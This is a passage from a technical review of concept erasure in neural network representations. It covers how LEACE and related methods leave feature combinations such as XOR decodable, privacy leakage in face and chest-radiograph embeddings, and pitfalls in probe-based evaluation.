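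B also becomes harder to read, because the two large cells, (0, 0) and (1, 1), are now 0.4 apart instead of 1. He and colleagues use this argument to predict, from pre-erasure statistics alone, how much AUROC a linear probe for B loses. Across 85 pairs of features, the prediction was off by about 0.003 on average for the part of the loss that comes from comparing inputs with different values of A.

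They also prove a version of the conflict for any eraser and any reader. Suppose B is more common among inputs with A, and a reader computes a score from the erased activations. If the score's distribution depends only on B and the score carries any information about B, its distribution must differ between inputs with and without A. Complete removal of A rules out that difference, because it makes the erased activations independent of A. Every score that is informative about B must therefore depend on A among inputs with B, among inputs without B, or both.

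### How much leaks in practice

He et al. measured conditional leakage in embeddings, the output vectors of image encoders. They were concerned about privacy. A hospital might want to erase a sensitive attribute from its embeddings before sharing them so that others can detect one condition. Here, the sensitive attribute is A and the shared task is B.

Knowing B already reveals something about an associated A without any embedding. The best AUROC for A from B alone is

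1/2 + 1/2 |P(B = 1 | A = 1) − P(B = 1 | A = 0)|.

To exclude this contribution, they computed a conditional AUROC, which compares only pairs of inputs with the same value of B. They fitted the eraser on one set of people, trained classifiers for A on a second set and tested them on a third.

Their larger experiment used CelebA, a collection of 202,599 photographs of faces with 40 yes/no labels such as "smiling" and "high cheekbones". It covered 85 ordered pairs of these labels and four encoders. On new people, the better of a logistic regression and a small neural network, both with access to B, gave these averages:

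| Encoder | Conditional AUROC after LEACE | Share of the original conditional leakage that remained |
|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 0.900 | 96.3% |
| DINOv2 | 0.895 | 97.3% |
| SigLIP | 0.899 | 95.5% |
| MAE | 0.860 | 91.5% |

A neural network given only the erased embeddings, without B, reached 0.863 to 0.903 on all pairs of inputs, so these scores do not mean that knowing B made A recoverable. Most of the leakage is therefore nonlinear information about A, which LEACE is not designed to remove.

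A logistic regression with B as an extra input comes closer to measuring the linear part. For CLIP, its conditional AUROC was 0.579, rising to 0.619 on the most strongly associated third of the pairs. The covariance formula predicts this increase with association. However, this classifier cannot reverse its direction between groups, so it misses the kind of leakage that an XOR of balanced features produces. The neural network can detect that kind, but its result doesn't separate it from other nonlinear leakage. The CelebA results therefore don't show how much of A returns through XOR alone.

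The second experiment used 19,237 chest radiographs from a hospital in New Zealand. B was pneumothorax, a collapsed lung, and A was the presence of a chest tube, which reveals past treatment. The two are strongly associated: 88% of the images with a tube show a pneumothorax, compared with 11% of those without. The diagnosis alone therefore ranks tube status with an AUROC of 0.886. With embeddings from RAD-DINO, an encoder trained on chest radiographs, the results were:

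| Target and reader | Before erasure | After LEACE |
|---|---|---|
| Tube, all images, reader without diagnosis | 0.934 | 0.804 |
| Tube, same diagnosis, reader with diagnosis | 0.870 | 0.771 |
| Tube, same diagnosis, logistic regression only | 0.822 | 0.606 |
| Pneumothorax, linear probe | 0.907 | 0.731 |
| Pneumothorax, neural network | 0.918 | 0.897 |

The second row shows that the erased embeddings still distinguish patients with and without a tube when the diagnosis is the same. An auditor who looked only at the first row would miss this, because the embeddings' score of 0.804 is lower than that of the diagnosis alone, which suggests that they reveal nothing more about tube status. For two other encoders, DINOv2 and BiomedCLIP, the conditional AUROCs after LEACE were 0.671 and 0.648. These understate the leakage because the selection procedure sometimes picked the weaker classifier.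 The neural network alone reached 0.723 and 0.731.

The linear probe for pneumothorax also shows the predicted shift. LEACE pushed images with a tube toward the healthy side, as in the numerical case above. Before erasure, the probe distinguished lungs with a pneumothorax and a tube from lungs with neither at an AUROC of 0.949, which fell to 0.614 after LEACE. For pneumothoraces without a tube, the AUROC fell much less, from 0.886 to 0.808.

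Some of the linear leakage on new patients comes from estimation error in the eraser. To remove this source, He and colleagues refitted LEACE on the same embeddings that it would release. With RAD-DINO embeddings and the diagnosis as inputs, logistic regression then scored 0.564 at ranking patients by tube status among those without a pneumothorax and 0.530 among those with one. The other encoders scored between 0.526 and 0.576. When the researchers instead erased tube status within each diagnosis group, RAD-DINO's scores fell to 0.502 and 0.483.

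The proof guarantees some leakage in this setting because the diagnosis stays linearly readable, so the experiment mainly measures how large the leakage is. The linear part of the leakage that one shared direction can read is small, and it is hard to measure precisely because each test set has only 34 images with a tube and no pneumothorax. In the main experiment, shuffled labels produced conditional AUROCs of up to about 0.578 by chance.

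One edit, post-hoc orthogonalisation, made the leakage worse than it was without erasure. It subtracts from each embedding the part that a regression on A predicts. A neural network's conditional AUROC for the tube rose from 0.877 to 0.944 for RAD-DINO and from 0.803 to 0.946 for BiomedCLIP.

This can happen when A and B are correlated. Suppose the activations carry only B, along a vector b, and A and B agree in 80% of balanced data. The mean activations with and without A then differ by 0.6b. Subtracting 0.6b from every input with A makes the means equal. But among inputs with the same value of B, those with A now differ by 0.6b from those without it. There was no such difference before, so the edit has written A into the activations. LEACE would instead delete the direction b, which hides A but also removes B. Marks's centring avoids the problem because the name and "not" are uncorrelated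 in his statements.

### Recovery from a population of neurons

In these privacy tests, B comes from outside the representation. But when an eraser removes only A, the same activation can hold both B and the XOR, so a reader can recover A from the activation alone. Neuroscience has a precedent for this in brain recordings.

A neuron has nonlinear mixed selectivity when two variables have an interaction effect on its response. According to *Using fMRI to examine nonlinear mixed selectivity tuning to task and category*, the response to a combination of features is then not the sum of the responses to the separate features. For two yes/no variables, this interaction is a nonzero coordinate of w. Johnston, Palmer and Freedman (2020), in *Nonlinear mixed selectivity supports reliable neural computation*, write that sensory, decision-making and motor areas almost always mix different features nonlinearly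 to some degree.

The experiment closest to concept erasure used recordings from single neurons in the prefrontal cortex of monkeys remembering sequences of objects. The researchers removed each neuron's selectivity for one aspect of the task but could still decode that aspect from the population as a whole. They attributed this to neurons tuned to mixtures of aspects.

Two idealised neurons are enough to reproduce the effect. One fires when B is true, and the other fires when exactly one of A and B is true. In balanced data, neither neuron's average response depends on A, so each looks unselective for it, but their responses together determine A. The pair linearly guards A, but a decoder can still recover A by first identifying the whole combination of task conditions and then looking up A's value.

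The type of decoder also matters in *A distributed and efficient population code of mixed selectivity neurons*, where the correct choice in a navigation task was the XOR of two cues. A linear decoder can read this XOR from neurons with nonlinear mixed selectivity, but only a nonlinear decoder can compute it from neurons that each respond to a single cue. A nonlinear decoder with access to one cue and the XOR could also recover the other cue, because XORing those two inputs gives the other cue.

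The monkey experiment altered recorded data, not a working brain. It shows that the information was available, but not whether later brain areas would have restored the signal if it had been removed in a living animal.

### Can later layers restore an erased feature?

An experimenter can erase A from an activation in a neural network and let the remaining layers run. Those layers are nonlinear, and recovering A from B and XOR takes only two neurons, far fewer than a feed-forward block has. A later block could therefore write A back along a new direction, where a linear probe would find it.

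Zhang, Bietti and colleagues (2026), in *A Mechanistic Interpretability Study of an Astronomy Foundation Model*, observed an erased quantity return in AION-1, a transformer trained on astronomical observations. They used the model to predict a galaxy's redshift, which indicates its distance, from an image (576 tokens) and nine brightness and dust measurements (nine tokens). They erased spatial extent, measured by how much of a galaxy's light falls outside a small central aperture. Spatial extent matters for the prediction. When the researchers replaced each image with a compact blob of the same brightness, the share of variance in redshift that the model explained (R²) fell from 0.931 to 0.556.

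They averaged the activations over all tokens after the first of the encoder's twelve blocks, fitted LEACE to these averages, and applied the resulting edit at every token. They then let the other blocks run and trained new linear probes at each stage:

| Stage | R² for spatial extent, no erasure | R² after LEACE |
|---|---|---|
| Output of block 1 | 0.903 | 0.000 |
| After the attention part of block 2 | 0.912 | 0.909 |
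| End of the encoder | 0.936 | 0.913 |

One attention step restored nearly all of the linear signal. Overfitting can't explain this, because the probe at block 1 failed on galaxies not used to fit the eraser. With 54,204 training galaxies and 768 dimensions, the class statistics are also much easier to estimate than for the city statements. A control eraser fitted to shuffled labels left spatial extent readable throughout.

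The redshift information that came back did not fully replace what LEACE removed. A linear probe for redshift at the end of the encoder explained 0.865 of the variance after the erasure, compared with 0.918 without it and 0.908 with the control eraser.

Zhang and colleagues don't establish how spatial extent returned, and they say they can't tell from their measurements whether the encoder recomputes the erased representation or forms a different one. The encoder could have reconstructed spatial extent from surviving combinations, but two aspects of the experiment suggest simpler explanations.

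The first is that LEACE's guarantee covered only the average over tokens. If one token holds +A and another holds −A along the same direction, their average is zero, so A doesn't show up in the averaged activation. But if an attention head gives the tokens weights of 0.7 and 0.3, its output is 0.4A. The individual tokens still contained the information, and an unequally weighted sum was enough to reveal it.

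AION-1 can also calculate spatial extent from the image tokens by the end of its first attention step. A probe on the averaged tokens reached an R² of 0.577 before the first block and 0.892 after that step. The attention part of block 2 may have repeated this kind of calculation, comparing the centre of the image with its edges. The circuit of two ReLU neurons can't have caused this return, because the return happened before the feed-forward part of block 2.

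Attention could still combine features by multiplying them. Its weights depend on the contents of the tokens, so a head can multiply a quantity from one token by a quantity from another, and recovering A from B and X requires such a product. A further experiment could distinguish this from a plain weighted sum by fixing every attention weight at its average over many galaxies, which would make attention linear apart from normalisation steps. If spatial extent still returned, unequal weighting of the tokens would be enough to explain it. If it did not, the return would depend on weights that change with the input, but the experiment would not show which combinations were involved.

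A language model can also recover an erased feature without using a surviving XOR. Suppose an experimenter erases the name and "not" features from the activation at the full stop of a city statement. The tokens "Alice" and "not" still have their own activations, and the next attention layer can read both features from them again. To attribute a feature's return to a combination, the experimenter would have to apply the erasure at every token, confirm with refitted probes that no single token still reveals either feature, and then show that the feature does not return when the combination is also removed.

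## What has to be erased to remove the combination as well?

An eraser must treat A and B jointly to remove their combination as well as the individual features. Erasing each feature separately can leave the combination intact, even if both erasures are thorough.

In the example from He and colleagues, the activation contains only X = A XOR B, where A and B are independent features that are each true half of the time. X is independent of each feature on its own, so even a perfect nonlinear eraser for either one has nothing to remove.

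Mutual information gives a limit on how much can remain. Write I(Z; A) for the number of bits that an erased activation Z reveals about A. If Z reveals nothing about A alone and nothing about B alone, then

I(Z; A, B) = I(Z; A) + I(Z; B | A) = I(Z; B | A) ≤ 1 bit.

The two features contain two bits between them, so separate erasure can leave up to half of that information, and XOR reaches the limit.

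Even an ideal eraser can create this situation. *Principled Nonlinear Concept Erasure and Steering* (Simai, Ravfogel and Shaham, 2026) calls an erasure perfect if its output is independent of the erased feature and keeps as much information as possible about the original activation. Suppose that the activation holds both A and B. A perfect eraser for A can output either B or X, because both are independent of A and both keep one bit. If a perfect eraser for B is applied next, it deletes everything if the first output was B, but leaves X intact.

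### Erasing the joint label

Joint-label erasure uses one label with four values, one for each cell. As Saillenfest and Lemberger (2025) note in *Nonlinear Concept Erasure*, linear erasure of a label with several values requires every class to have the same mean. Here the classes are the cells, so after an edit with matrix P the expression

A Pu + B Pv + AB Pw

has to be the same for all four combinations of A and B. It is zero when both features are false. Setting only A to 1 shows that Pu = 0, setting only B to 1 shows that Pv = 0, and setting both to 1 then shows that Pw = 0. LEACE removes at most K − 1 dimensions for a label with K values, so the joint label costs at most three. Erasing A and B separately costs up to two.

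Erasing three yes/no labels (A, B and either AND or XOR) has the same result. The indicator of each cell is a weighted sum of a constant, A, B and AB, where AB is the AND label. For example, "A but not B" is A − AB. Once the activations have no covariance with A, B and AB, they have none with any cell's indicator. XOR is A + B − 2AB, so it can replace AND as the third label. Linearly erasing A, B and AND therefore also removes any linear trace of XOR.

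Joint-label erasure also holds up better when base rates change. Suppose erasing A and B separately on balanced data leaves the cells at +0.25 Pw and −0.25 Pw, and the same eraser is then applied to texts where each feature is independently true 10% of the time. The mean is now −0.2 Pw for inputs with A and +0.2 Pw for inputs without it, so a linear probe can read A again. Joint-label erasure prevents this by giving all four cells the same mean, so that changing their frequencies can't separate the mean with A from the mean without it. It also removes the linear part of conditional leakage, because inputs with and without A have the same mean within each group of B.

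Like other linear erasure, joint-label LEACE does not touch an XOR that affects only how widely the activations spread.

### Removing one feature within each value of the other

Sometimes B has to stay readable, as when a hospital shares embeddings for a diagnosis. For such cases, He and colleagues propose task-conditional LEACE (TC-LEACE), which uses a single affine map to erase A within each value of B. Fitting the map requires both labels, but it can then be applied to new inputs without either.

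The cell means determine which directions it removes. Switching A on moves the mean by u without B and by u + w with B. If r₀ and r₁ are again the shares of inputs with A in the two groups, the covariances with A are

c₀ = r₀(1 − r₀) u and c₁ = r₁(1 − r₁)(u + w).

These two vectors span the same subspace as u and w, so TC-LEACE removes at most two dimensions, which contain the whole interaction. The remaining cell means are a constant plus B Pv, so the linear signal for B remains unless v lies in the span of u and w.

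With balanced, independent features, this also erases XOR linearly, because XOR has no covariance with B. AND remains partly readable because it is true only when B is true. Without noise, a probe that reads B predicts AND with an AUROC of 5/6. Also running ordinary LEACE for B removes v, and the two edits together have the same null space as joint-label LEACE.

If A and B are associated, TC-LEACE deliberately leaves A readable to the extent that B predicts it. He and colleagues derive the remaining covariance:

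Cov(Px, A) = (r₁ − r₀) Cov(Px, B).

On the chest radiographs, where A is a chest tube and B is a pneumothorax, the AUROCs with RAD-DINO embeddings were:

| Target and reader | LEACE | TC-LEACE |
|---|---|---|
| Pneumothorax, linear probe | 0.731 | 0.865 |
| Pneumothorax, neural network | 0.897 | 0.903 |
| Tube, same diagnosis, reader with diagnosis | 0.771 | 0.767 |
| Tube, same diagnosis, logistic regression only | 0.606 | 0.624 |
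| Tube, all images, reader without diagnosis | 0.804 | 0.857 |

The linear probe for pneumothorax had scored 0.907 before erasure, so TC-LEACE avoided about three quarters of the loss that LEACE caused. Part of this gain could come from keeping tubes as a shortcut to the diagnosis, but not all of it, because the probe was also better after TC-LEACE than after LEACE at distinguishing pneumothoraces without a tube from images with neither (0.854 against 0.808).

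Conditional leakage hardly changed, since most of it is nonlinear. The last row, where TC-LEACE looks worse, also counts information about the tube that comes from the diagnosis itself. The slight disadvantage with logistic regression came entirely from patients without a pneumothorax, for whom the eraser had to estimate a direction in 768 dimensions from only about 100 images with a tube. When the researchers fitted the erasers on the same embeddings they would release, a neural network's conditional AUROC was 0.655 after TC-LEACE and 0.740 after LEACE.

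On the CelebA faces, TC-LEACE helped more when the two labels were more strongly associated. In the most strongly associated third of the pairs, it avoided about two thirds of the linear probe's loss from comparing inputs with different values of A. In the least associated third, it did slightly worse than LEACE, probably because it removes up to two directions while LEACE removes one. The average improvement over all 85 pairs was not statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons.

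*Privacy-Preserving Deep Joint Source-Channel Coding with In-Loop Concept Erasure* describes using a separate LEACE projection for each value of B instead. For a yes/no feature A, each input then loses only one direction, but the system has to predict B to choose the projection. In a test on CelebA with smiling as B and sex as A, a neural network identified sex with 54.8% accuracy, below the 58.0% achievable from the smiling label alone. As with the chest radiographs, such a score does not rule out leakage among people with the same value of B.

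### Intersecting groups and fairness

Combinations also matter in fairness research, where a classifier can treat each single group equally and still treat their intersections very differently. Kearns and colleagues called this fairness gerrymandering in 2018. Suppose that sex and race are independent in a balanced population, and a classifier approves exactly the white men and the women of colour. It approves half of the men, half of the women, half of the white people and half of the people of colour, but every white man and no white woman. Its decision is an XOR of the two attributes with yes and no swapped, so it has zero covariance with either one.

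*Evaluating Debiasing Techniques for Intersectional Biases* (Subramanian, Han and colleagues, 2021) extended INLP to intersectional groups. It compared three sets of labels: the single attributes, the full intersections such as "white woman", and both of these plus every partial intersection. Each round trains a linear classifier for every label in the set, stacks the classifiers' weight vectors and projects all of them out.

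This uses up dimensions quickly. Their dataset of tweets labelled for hate speech records each writer's gender, age, location and race as binary attributes. For each attribute, a group can include writers with one value, the other, or both, which gives 3⁴ − 1 = 80 groups, excluding the group of everyone. Each round therefore removed 80 dimensions, and the hate speech classifier's performance dropped sharply after four rounds. Subramanian and colleagues solved this by projecting out only the principal component of the stacked weight vectors in each round.

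Most of those 80 dimensions did not need to be removed. Four yes/no attributes define 16 cells, and each of the 80 groups is a union of cells. The covariances between the activations and all the group labels therefore span at most 15 dimensions, and joint-label LEACE would remove only those. INLP removes more because it uses the weight vectors of trained classifiers, which generally don't lie entirely within that space.

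To measure fairness, the researchers computed each group's true positive rate, the share of its hateful tweets that the classifier caught, and compared it with the overall rate. They then chose the fairest version whose performance on development data was at most 5% or 10% below the original's. On test data, the results for INLP were:

| Groups used for erasure | Allowed loss | F1 score | Average gap | Largest gap |
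|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 0.806 | 0.102 | 0.338 |
| Single attributes | 5% | 0.763 | 0.079 | 0.333 |
| Full intersections | 5% | 0.785 | 0.083 | 0.312 |
| All 80 groups | 5% | 0.778 | 0.086 | 0.453 |
| Single attributes | 10% | 0.732 | 0.076 | 0.242 |
| Full intersections | 10% | 0.736 | 0.064 | 0.258 |
| All 80 groups | 10% | 0.737 | 0.054 | 0.199 |

Erasing all 80 groups gave the smallest gaps when the researchers allowed a 10% loss, but the largest when they allowed only 5%. The second task was to tell nurses from surgeons by their biographies, which were labeled by gender and by the wealth of the person's country. The average gap on this task was about the same for all three sets (0.087 to 0.090). With a 10% loss allowed, erasing every group reduced the largest gap from 0.291 to 0.224, but also lowered F1 from 0.949 to 0.904.

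These results modestly support erasing intersections. The gaps pool single attributes with intersections, so it is unclear which kind shrank. Penalising unequal true positive rates during the classifier's training gave smaller average gaps than INLP on both tasks, even when only the single attributes were constrained. A classifier's gap between intersecting groups can therefore shrink even if the method doesn't target intersections. Equal true positive rates also don't show that the activations have lost the combination, since a classifier may not use it.

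### Nonlinear erasers need the joint label too

Nonlinear erasers are designed to match the whole distribution of activations across label values, so they could also remove an XOR that shows up only in the spread of the activations. But they too remove only what depends on the label they are given.

LEOPARD, Saillenfest and Lemberger's method, learns an orthogonal projection onto a chosen number of dimensions. Training minimises a kernel-based distance between the classes, which is zero only when their distributions are the same. If the label is A, a balanced XOR signal contributes nothing to this distance, because it has the same distribution with and without A. To erase several concepts, Saillenfest and Lemberger suggest adding up one loss for each. For A and B, both losses can be zero while XOR remains intact. With the joint label, LEOPARD would add up the distances between all six pairs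 of cells, and this sum is zero only if all four cells have the same distribution.

*Obliviator Reveals the Cost of Nonlinear Guardedness in Concept Erasure* (Akbari, Afshari and Boddeti, 2026) introduces Obliviator, a method that trains a series of encoders. Each encoder minimises HSIC, a kernel measure of dependence, between its output and the unwanted label. With suitable kernels, HSIC is zero only if the two are independent. The training objective also rewards dependence on the original activation, to preserve other information. It therefore doesn't penalise keeping XOR when the label is A alone, and can reward it, but it penalises any trace of XOR when the label is the cell.

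Simai and colleagues use the same measure in an autoencoder, whose decoder reconstructs the activation from the erased version plus the label. If the decoder receives only A, the erased version has to supply the rest, and keeping XOR is one way to do that. If the decoder receives the cell, it already has A, B and XOR. Their theoretical guarantee requires everything else in the activation to be independent of the label. This assumption is stronger for the joint label, because content can be independent of A and of B separately but still depend on the pair. The guarantee also assumes perfect reconstruction and complete independence, which real training may not achieve.

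MANCE, the method of Avitan and colleagues, repeatedly trains a small neural network to predict the label, then moves each activation to weaken that prediction. It restricts the moves to directions in which nearby natural activations vary. The best version, MANCE++, first applies LEACE and then removes two directions in which the classes differ most in their covariance. When the label is A, none of these steps targets a balanced XOR, again because the XOR's distribution does not depend on A. Avitan and colleagues present the method for yes/no labels and suggest training one network per class for labels with more values, so the joint label would need four, one for each cell.

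These methods remove single labels well, though they sometimes remove a lot of other information too. In a test on BERT's representations of biographies, LEOPARD reduced a neural network's accuracy on gender from 99.4% to 55.9%, where guessing gives 53.5%. But it kept only 150 dimensions, and accuracy on profession fell from 80.0% to 65.5%. On the language-model tasks, Avitan and colleagues allowed each method to lower accuracy on a control concept by at most 3 percentage points. MANCE++ stayed within this limit in 37 of 39 settings, and in 32 of those it brought the erased label to within half a point of the majority guess. Obliviator achieved that in 13 of 39.

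It is less clear how well nonlinear erasers remove a joint label. The main experiments with LEOPARD and MANCE erase one attribute at a time, and no attribute has more than three values (male-biased, female-biased and neutral words). Matching four cells is harder than matching two classes, because each cell has less data and the eraser must remove more information. CelebA would be a convenient test, since any two of its 40 labels define four cells. One could erase two labels jointly, then train new nonlinear classifiers to predict A, B, A AND B, and A XOR B.

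### Many features and small cells

The number of dimensions that joint-label erasure may have to remove grows quickly as features are added. N yes/no features have 2^N cells, so equalising the cell means can require removing up to 2^N − 1 dimensions. That is 15 for four features, 1,023 for ten and 8,191 for thirteen. An activation in LLaMA-2-13B has fewer than 8,191 dimensions, so in the worst case erasing thirteen features this way would leave nothing.

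A cheaper option is to erase every feature and the AND of every pair. This also removes the linear signal for every pairwise XOR, and takes at most

N + N(N − 1)/2

dimensions. Ten features then need 55 dimensions, but 100 features could still need 5,050. Combinations of three or more features can survive, including a three-way XOR.

Even when there are enough dimensions, there can be too little data to estimate which directions to erase. With ten balanced features, 2,400 training statements provide only about two examples per cell. Noise would then largely determine many of the erased directions, so the erasure would destroy unrelated information and leave part of the real signal in new inputs.

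Even two features can be a problem if they are rare. At base rates of 10%, the cell with both features holds only about 24 of those statements, compared with 600 in balanced data, so the variance of its estimated mean is 25 times as large. He and colleagues required at least 100 images per cell in every test fold, which excluded 15 of the 100 pairs of CelebA labels they had planned to study.

They also estimate how much of a single feature's signal such errors leave behind. In whitened coordinates with d dimensions, n training examples and a share p of them with the feature, the squared distance between the class means on new data is roughly

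(d − 1) / (n p(1 − p)).

This result does not depend on how strong the original signal was, provided it was strong compared with the estimation error. For TC-LEACE, the formula applies within each group of B. The radiographs without a pneumothorax include about 100 tube images, which gives a squared distance of nearly 8, enough for an ideal linear reader to reach an AUROC of about 0.98. The logistic regression scored 0.651 in that group, far below this rough upper limit, because it also had to estimate the leftover direction from limited data.

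The problem is worse when a cell is empty. If no "Alice" statement in the training data contains "not", the eraser can equalise only the other three cell means. This makes Pu and Pv zero, but the data contain no information about w. A new statement with both features can then differ from the others by Pw, which makes AND readable again.

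## When is leftover decodability evidence of a stored combination?

Suppose that an experimenter erases A and B, and a refitted linear probe can still read XOR. This is good evidence that the activations contain an interaction vector outside the erased directions. Whether the model stores the combination separately, for its own use, is a further question. The full inference has four steps:

1. The probe beats a constant guess on new inputs, so the erased activations covary with the combination.
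2. Remnants of A and B don't account for this covariance.
3. The covariance therefore comes from Pw, the part of the interaction vector w that the eraser preserves.
4. The model computes Pw as a combination of A and B and uses it later.

Errors in the experiment can invalidate steps 1 to 3. Step 4 doesn't follow even if the experiment is flawless, because interference between A and B, or a third feature, can produce the same Pw.

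### A failing frozen probe does not show removal

Punglia, Telwadkar and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Accuracy*, tried to remove the language of a maths problem from the activations of four language models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. Using 7,500 competition problems in eleven languages, they computed each language's mean activation and projected out the ten dimensions in which the means differ. They then tested whether probes could identify the language of 250 other problems, keeping all translations of a problem in the same cross-validation fold. For comparison, they also removed the ten directions with the most variance, found without the language labels.

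| Model | Frozen probe, language directions removed | Frozen probe, high-variance directions removed | Refitted probe, either edit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 35.7% | 36.4% | 100% |
| Qwen3-8B | 24.3% | 18.6% | 100% |
| R1-Distill-7B | 94.6% | 99.2% | 100% |
| GLM-Z1-9B | 33.7% | 29.1% | 100% |

The refitted probes lost no accuracy, staying above 99.7% at every layer and strength tested, even when the edit removed 100 dimensions. With shuffled labels, accuracy was about 9%. The frozen probes alone would suggest that the edit removed most of the language information in three of the models. But they also failed when the edit was chosen without regard to language, so their failure doesn't show that an edit targeted the right feature.

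The theorem about equal means makes the refitted probes' perfect scores more surprising. Projecting out every difference between the language means leaves all eleven means equal on the competition problems, so no linear probe could beat a constant guess there in log loss. But the test problems were grade-school questions from a different collection, and their language means must differ in further directions. The same ten dimensions captured 42% to 59% of the squared difference between translations on held-out competition problems and only 24% to 45% on the grade-school ones. An eraser for A and B therefore needs to be fitted on the same kind of text as the probes.

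Another common shortcut is to delete the single direction that a probe found and treat the feature as gone. Jiang (2026), in *Refit the Probe*, tested this on small models with 128-coordinate activations, each trained to track one of three quantities through a sequence: parity (the XOR of the bits so far), the product of a series of permutations, or the nesting depth of brackets. For each task, Jiang trained four copies of each of five architectures, then deleted the probe's direction from each model's activations and fitted a new probe. In 58 of the 60 models, the new probe's accuracy was within 0.02 of the original probe's. For parity in Mamba, a recurrent alternative to the transformer, accuracy went from 0.987 to 0.988.

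Jiang explains the result with an activation that contains the same label twice, (y, y). If the probe reads the first coordinate, deleting it leaves (0, y), and a new probe can read the label from the second. The deletion can still harm the model if later layers use the first coordinate. On bracket depth, the deletion reduced the models' task accuracy by close to a third, although the new probes lost no accuracy. Testing whether the label is still decodable therefore requires refitting the probe, not just measuring a change in the model's behaviour.

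Shrinking a direction without deleting it removes nothing that a refitted probe needs, because the probe can enlarge its weights to compensate. *When a Conceptor Complement Becomes Gain* (Razdan and Balamurugan, 2026) applied a soft filter of this type to activations labelled for seven personality traits, such as sycophancy, in three language models. Refitted probes had a balanced accuracy of 89.3% both with and without the filter.

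### Erasure that works on one sample and fails on another

A refitted probe needs training data that the eraser has not seen, because a probe trained on the eraser's own sample is guaranteed to score at chance. In He and colleagues' CelebA experiment, linear probes trained on photographs of other people and tested on a third group had an average AUROC of 0.538 to 0.554, depending on the encoder.

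This leak is about as large as the formula for an eraser's estimation error predicts. Each CelebA eraser was fitted on roughly 93,000 photographs, in 768 dimensions. For a label that is true half the time, the formula predicts that an ideal linear reader would reach an AUROC of 0.55.

With little data, the leak can be large. Razdan and Balamurugan had 200 examples per trait and used 120 to fit the eraser, 40 to train the probe and 40 to test it. The results, averaged over models and traits, were:

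| Edit | Balanced accuracy | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.893 | 0.928 |
| LEACE, one direction | 0.663 | 0.730 |
| One random direction | 0.893 | 0.927 |
| INLP, 20 directions | 0.669 | 0.752 |
| 20 random directions | 0.891 | 0.927 |

The comparison with random directions shows that LEACE removed information specific to the trait. But the trait was still clearly decodable, which is unsurprising because LEACE had to estimate a direction in more than a thousand dimensions from 120 examples.

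Such remnants can imitate an AND much more easily than an XOR. To see why, suppose that the erased activations still contain A r₁ + B r₂, where r₁ and r₂ are the remnants of the two feature vectors, and that there is no interaction. In balanced data,

Cov(x, AND) = (r₁ + r₂)/8 and Cov(x, XOR) = 0.

Suppose both features remain readable at an AUROC of 0.73, as the traits did after LEACE. If r₁ and r₂ are perpendicular and the noise is normal and equal in all directions, a linear probe can reach an AUROC of 0.71 for AND without any interaction. For XOR on balanced data, no linear probe can beat a constant guess in log loss unless there is an interaction. A log loss lower than the constant guess's is therefore evidence of an interaction, even if the erasure was incomplete.

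Accuracy is less safe than log loss, because a threshold on what remains of A and B can still compute a weak OR. If probes identify A and B with 66% accuracy, an additive probe can reach at most about 58% accuracy on XOR. Log loss is also unsafe when the four combinations of A and B are not equally common, because XOR then covaries with A or B.

### More dimensions than examples

The probes on the city statements had about 2,400 training examples in 5,120 dimensions. With fewer examples than dimensions, a linear probe can fit any labelling perfectly, even a random one, unless the points are arranged in a special way, so only accuracy on new statements is informative.

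LEACE also behaves differently in this situation. If a linear function fits A exactly on the fitting sample, the formula for LEACE reduces to

x′ = x − (A − p) δ,

where δ is the difference between the class means and p is the share of examples with A. This follows because the coefficient of δ in LEACE is then the exact label minus its mean. On its own sample, LEACE thus does the same as centring each class. On a new statement, it has to replace A with a noisy prediction. A probe trained on the eraser's sample therefore learns from activations that the edit changed in a different way from the test activations.

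High dimension also hides weak combinations. Suppose that erasure leaves the XOR class means Δ apart, with noise of standard deviation 1 in each of d dimensions. A probe that takes the difference between n balanced training examples' class means as its weight vector has an expected accuracy of about

Φ(½ Δ² / √(Δ² + 4d/n)).

For Δ = 1, an ideal probe would be right 69% of the time, but a probe fitted to 2,400 examples in 5,120 dimensions is right only 56% of the time. First reducing the activations to 200 principal components that still contain the signal raises this to 67%. In LLaMA-2-13B, the XOR of the name and "not" was visible between the sixth and tenth components, so such a reduction would probably have kept it.

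A random split of a small dataset can also push accuracy below 50%, as it probably did for some probes on the model with shuffled weights. Suppose that 50 statements mention a certain country and exactly half of them are true. If 40 of them land in the training set and 23 of those are true, only 2 of the 10 in the test set are true. A probe that learns to associate the country with truth is right for 58% of these statements in training and 20% in the test.

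Each city statement is also paired with its negation, which has the same name in front. If the train-test split ignores these pairs, about 80% of the test statements have their partner in the training set, with the same value for the name but the opposite value for XOR. A probe that memorises cities would then score too high on the name and too low on XOR. An experimenter could conclude that the name had survived erasure and the combination had not, when the reverse was true. Keeping each pair on the same side of the split prevents this. Punglia and colleagues did the same with translations, and He and colleagues with photographs of the same person.

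### Cues in the wording and computation in the probe

A probe can succeed on the combination by detecting a word that accompanies it. Suppose the statements use "isn't" for Alice's denials and "is not" for Bob's. Then "isn't" appears only when the statement is both Alice's and negated, so a probe can still detect the AND from that word after the name and the negation are erased. Making the cells equal in size doesn't help, because the wording still differs between them. The remedy is to train the probe on some phrasings and test it on others. Razdan and Balamurugan held out whole instruction templates and found that the methods ranked in the same order as before.

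With a nonlinear probe, the probe itself may compute the combination. Before erasure, a small neural network can read A and B and work out their XOR, so its success is no evidence about the model. Linear erasure doesn't end this problem, because it often leaves A and B readable to nonlinear probes. If a network still identifies A with accuracy a and B with accuracy b, and its errors are independent, it can compute XOR with accuracy

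ab + (1 − a)(1 − b).

If each feature can still be decoded with 85% accuracy and the errors are independent, combining the two guesses gives their XOR with 74.5% accuracy. A nonlinear probe for XOR has to exceed that figure before its accuracy suggests anything beyond remnants of the two features.

Nonlinear probes can recover much more information than linear ones. In one experiment in *Hidden not Deleted*, training had nearly eliminated a feature's contribution to the hidden layer of small autoencoders (networks that compress and reconstruct their input). A linear probe for the feature had an AUROC of 0.508, where 0.5 is chance, while boosted decision trees reached 0.718. Adding noise equal to 10% of the original activation size reduced the trees' AUROC to 0.506. The trees had found real information about the feature, but a noisier network probably could not use it.

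### How an existing combination can go undetected

Erasing A and B can also remove their combination by accident, if its direction overlaps with theirs. *Hidden not Deleted* demonstrates the extreme case with two single features. In 30 autoencoders with four hidden dimensions and 16 input features, the researchers set two features in exactly opposite directions. Erasing one with LEACE reduced its AUROC from 0.853 to 0.502, but also raised the error in reconstructing the other from 0.0203 to 0.0440. A combination would be damaged in the same way if w lay along a direction that the eraser removes.

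Partial overlap weakens the combination by an amount that depends on ρ, the cosine between w and the nearest direction in the erased plane:

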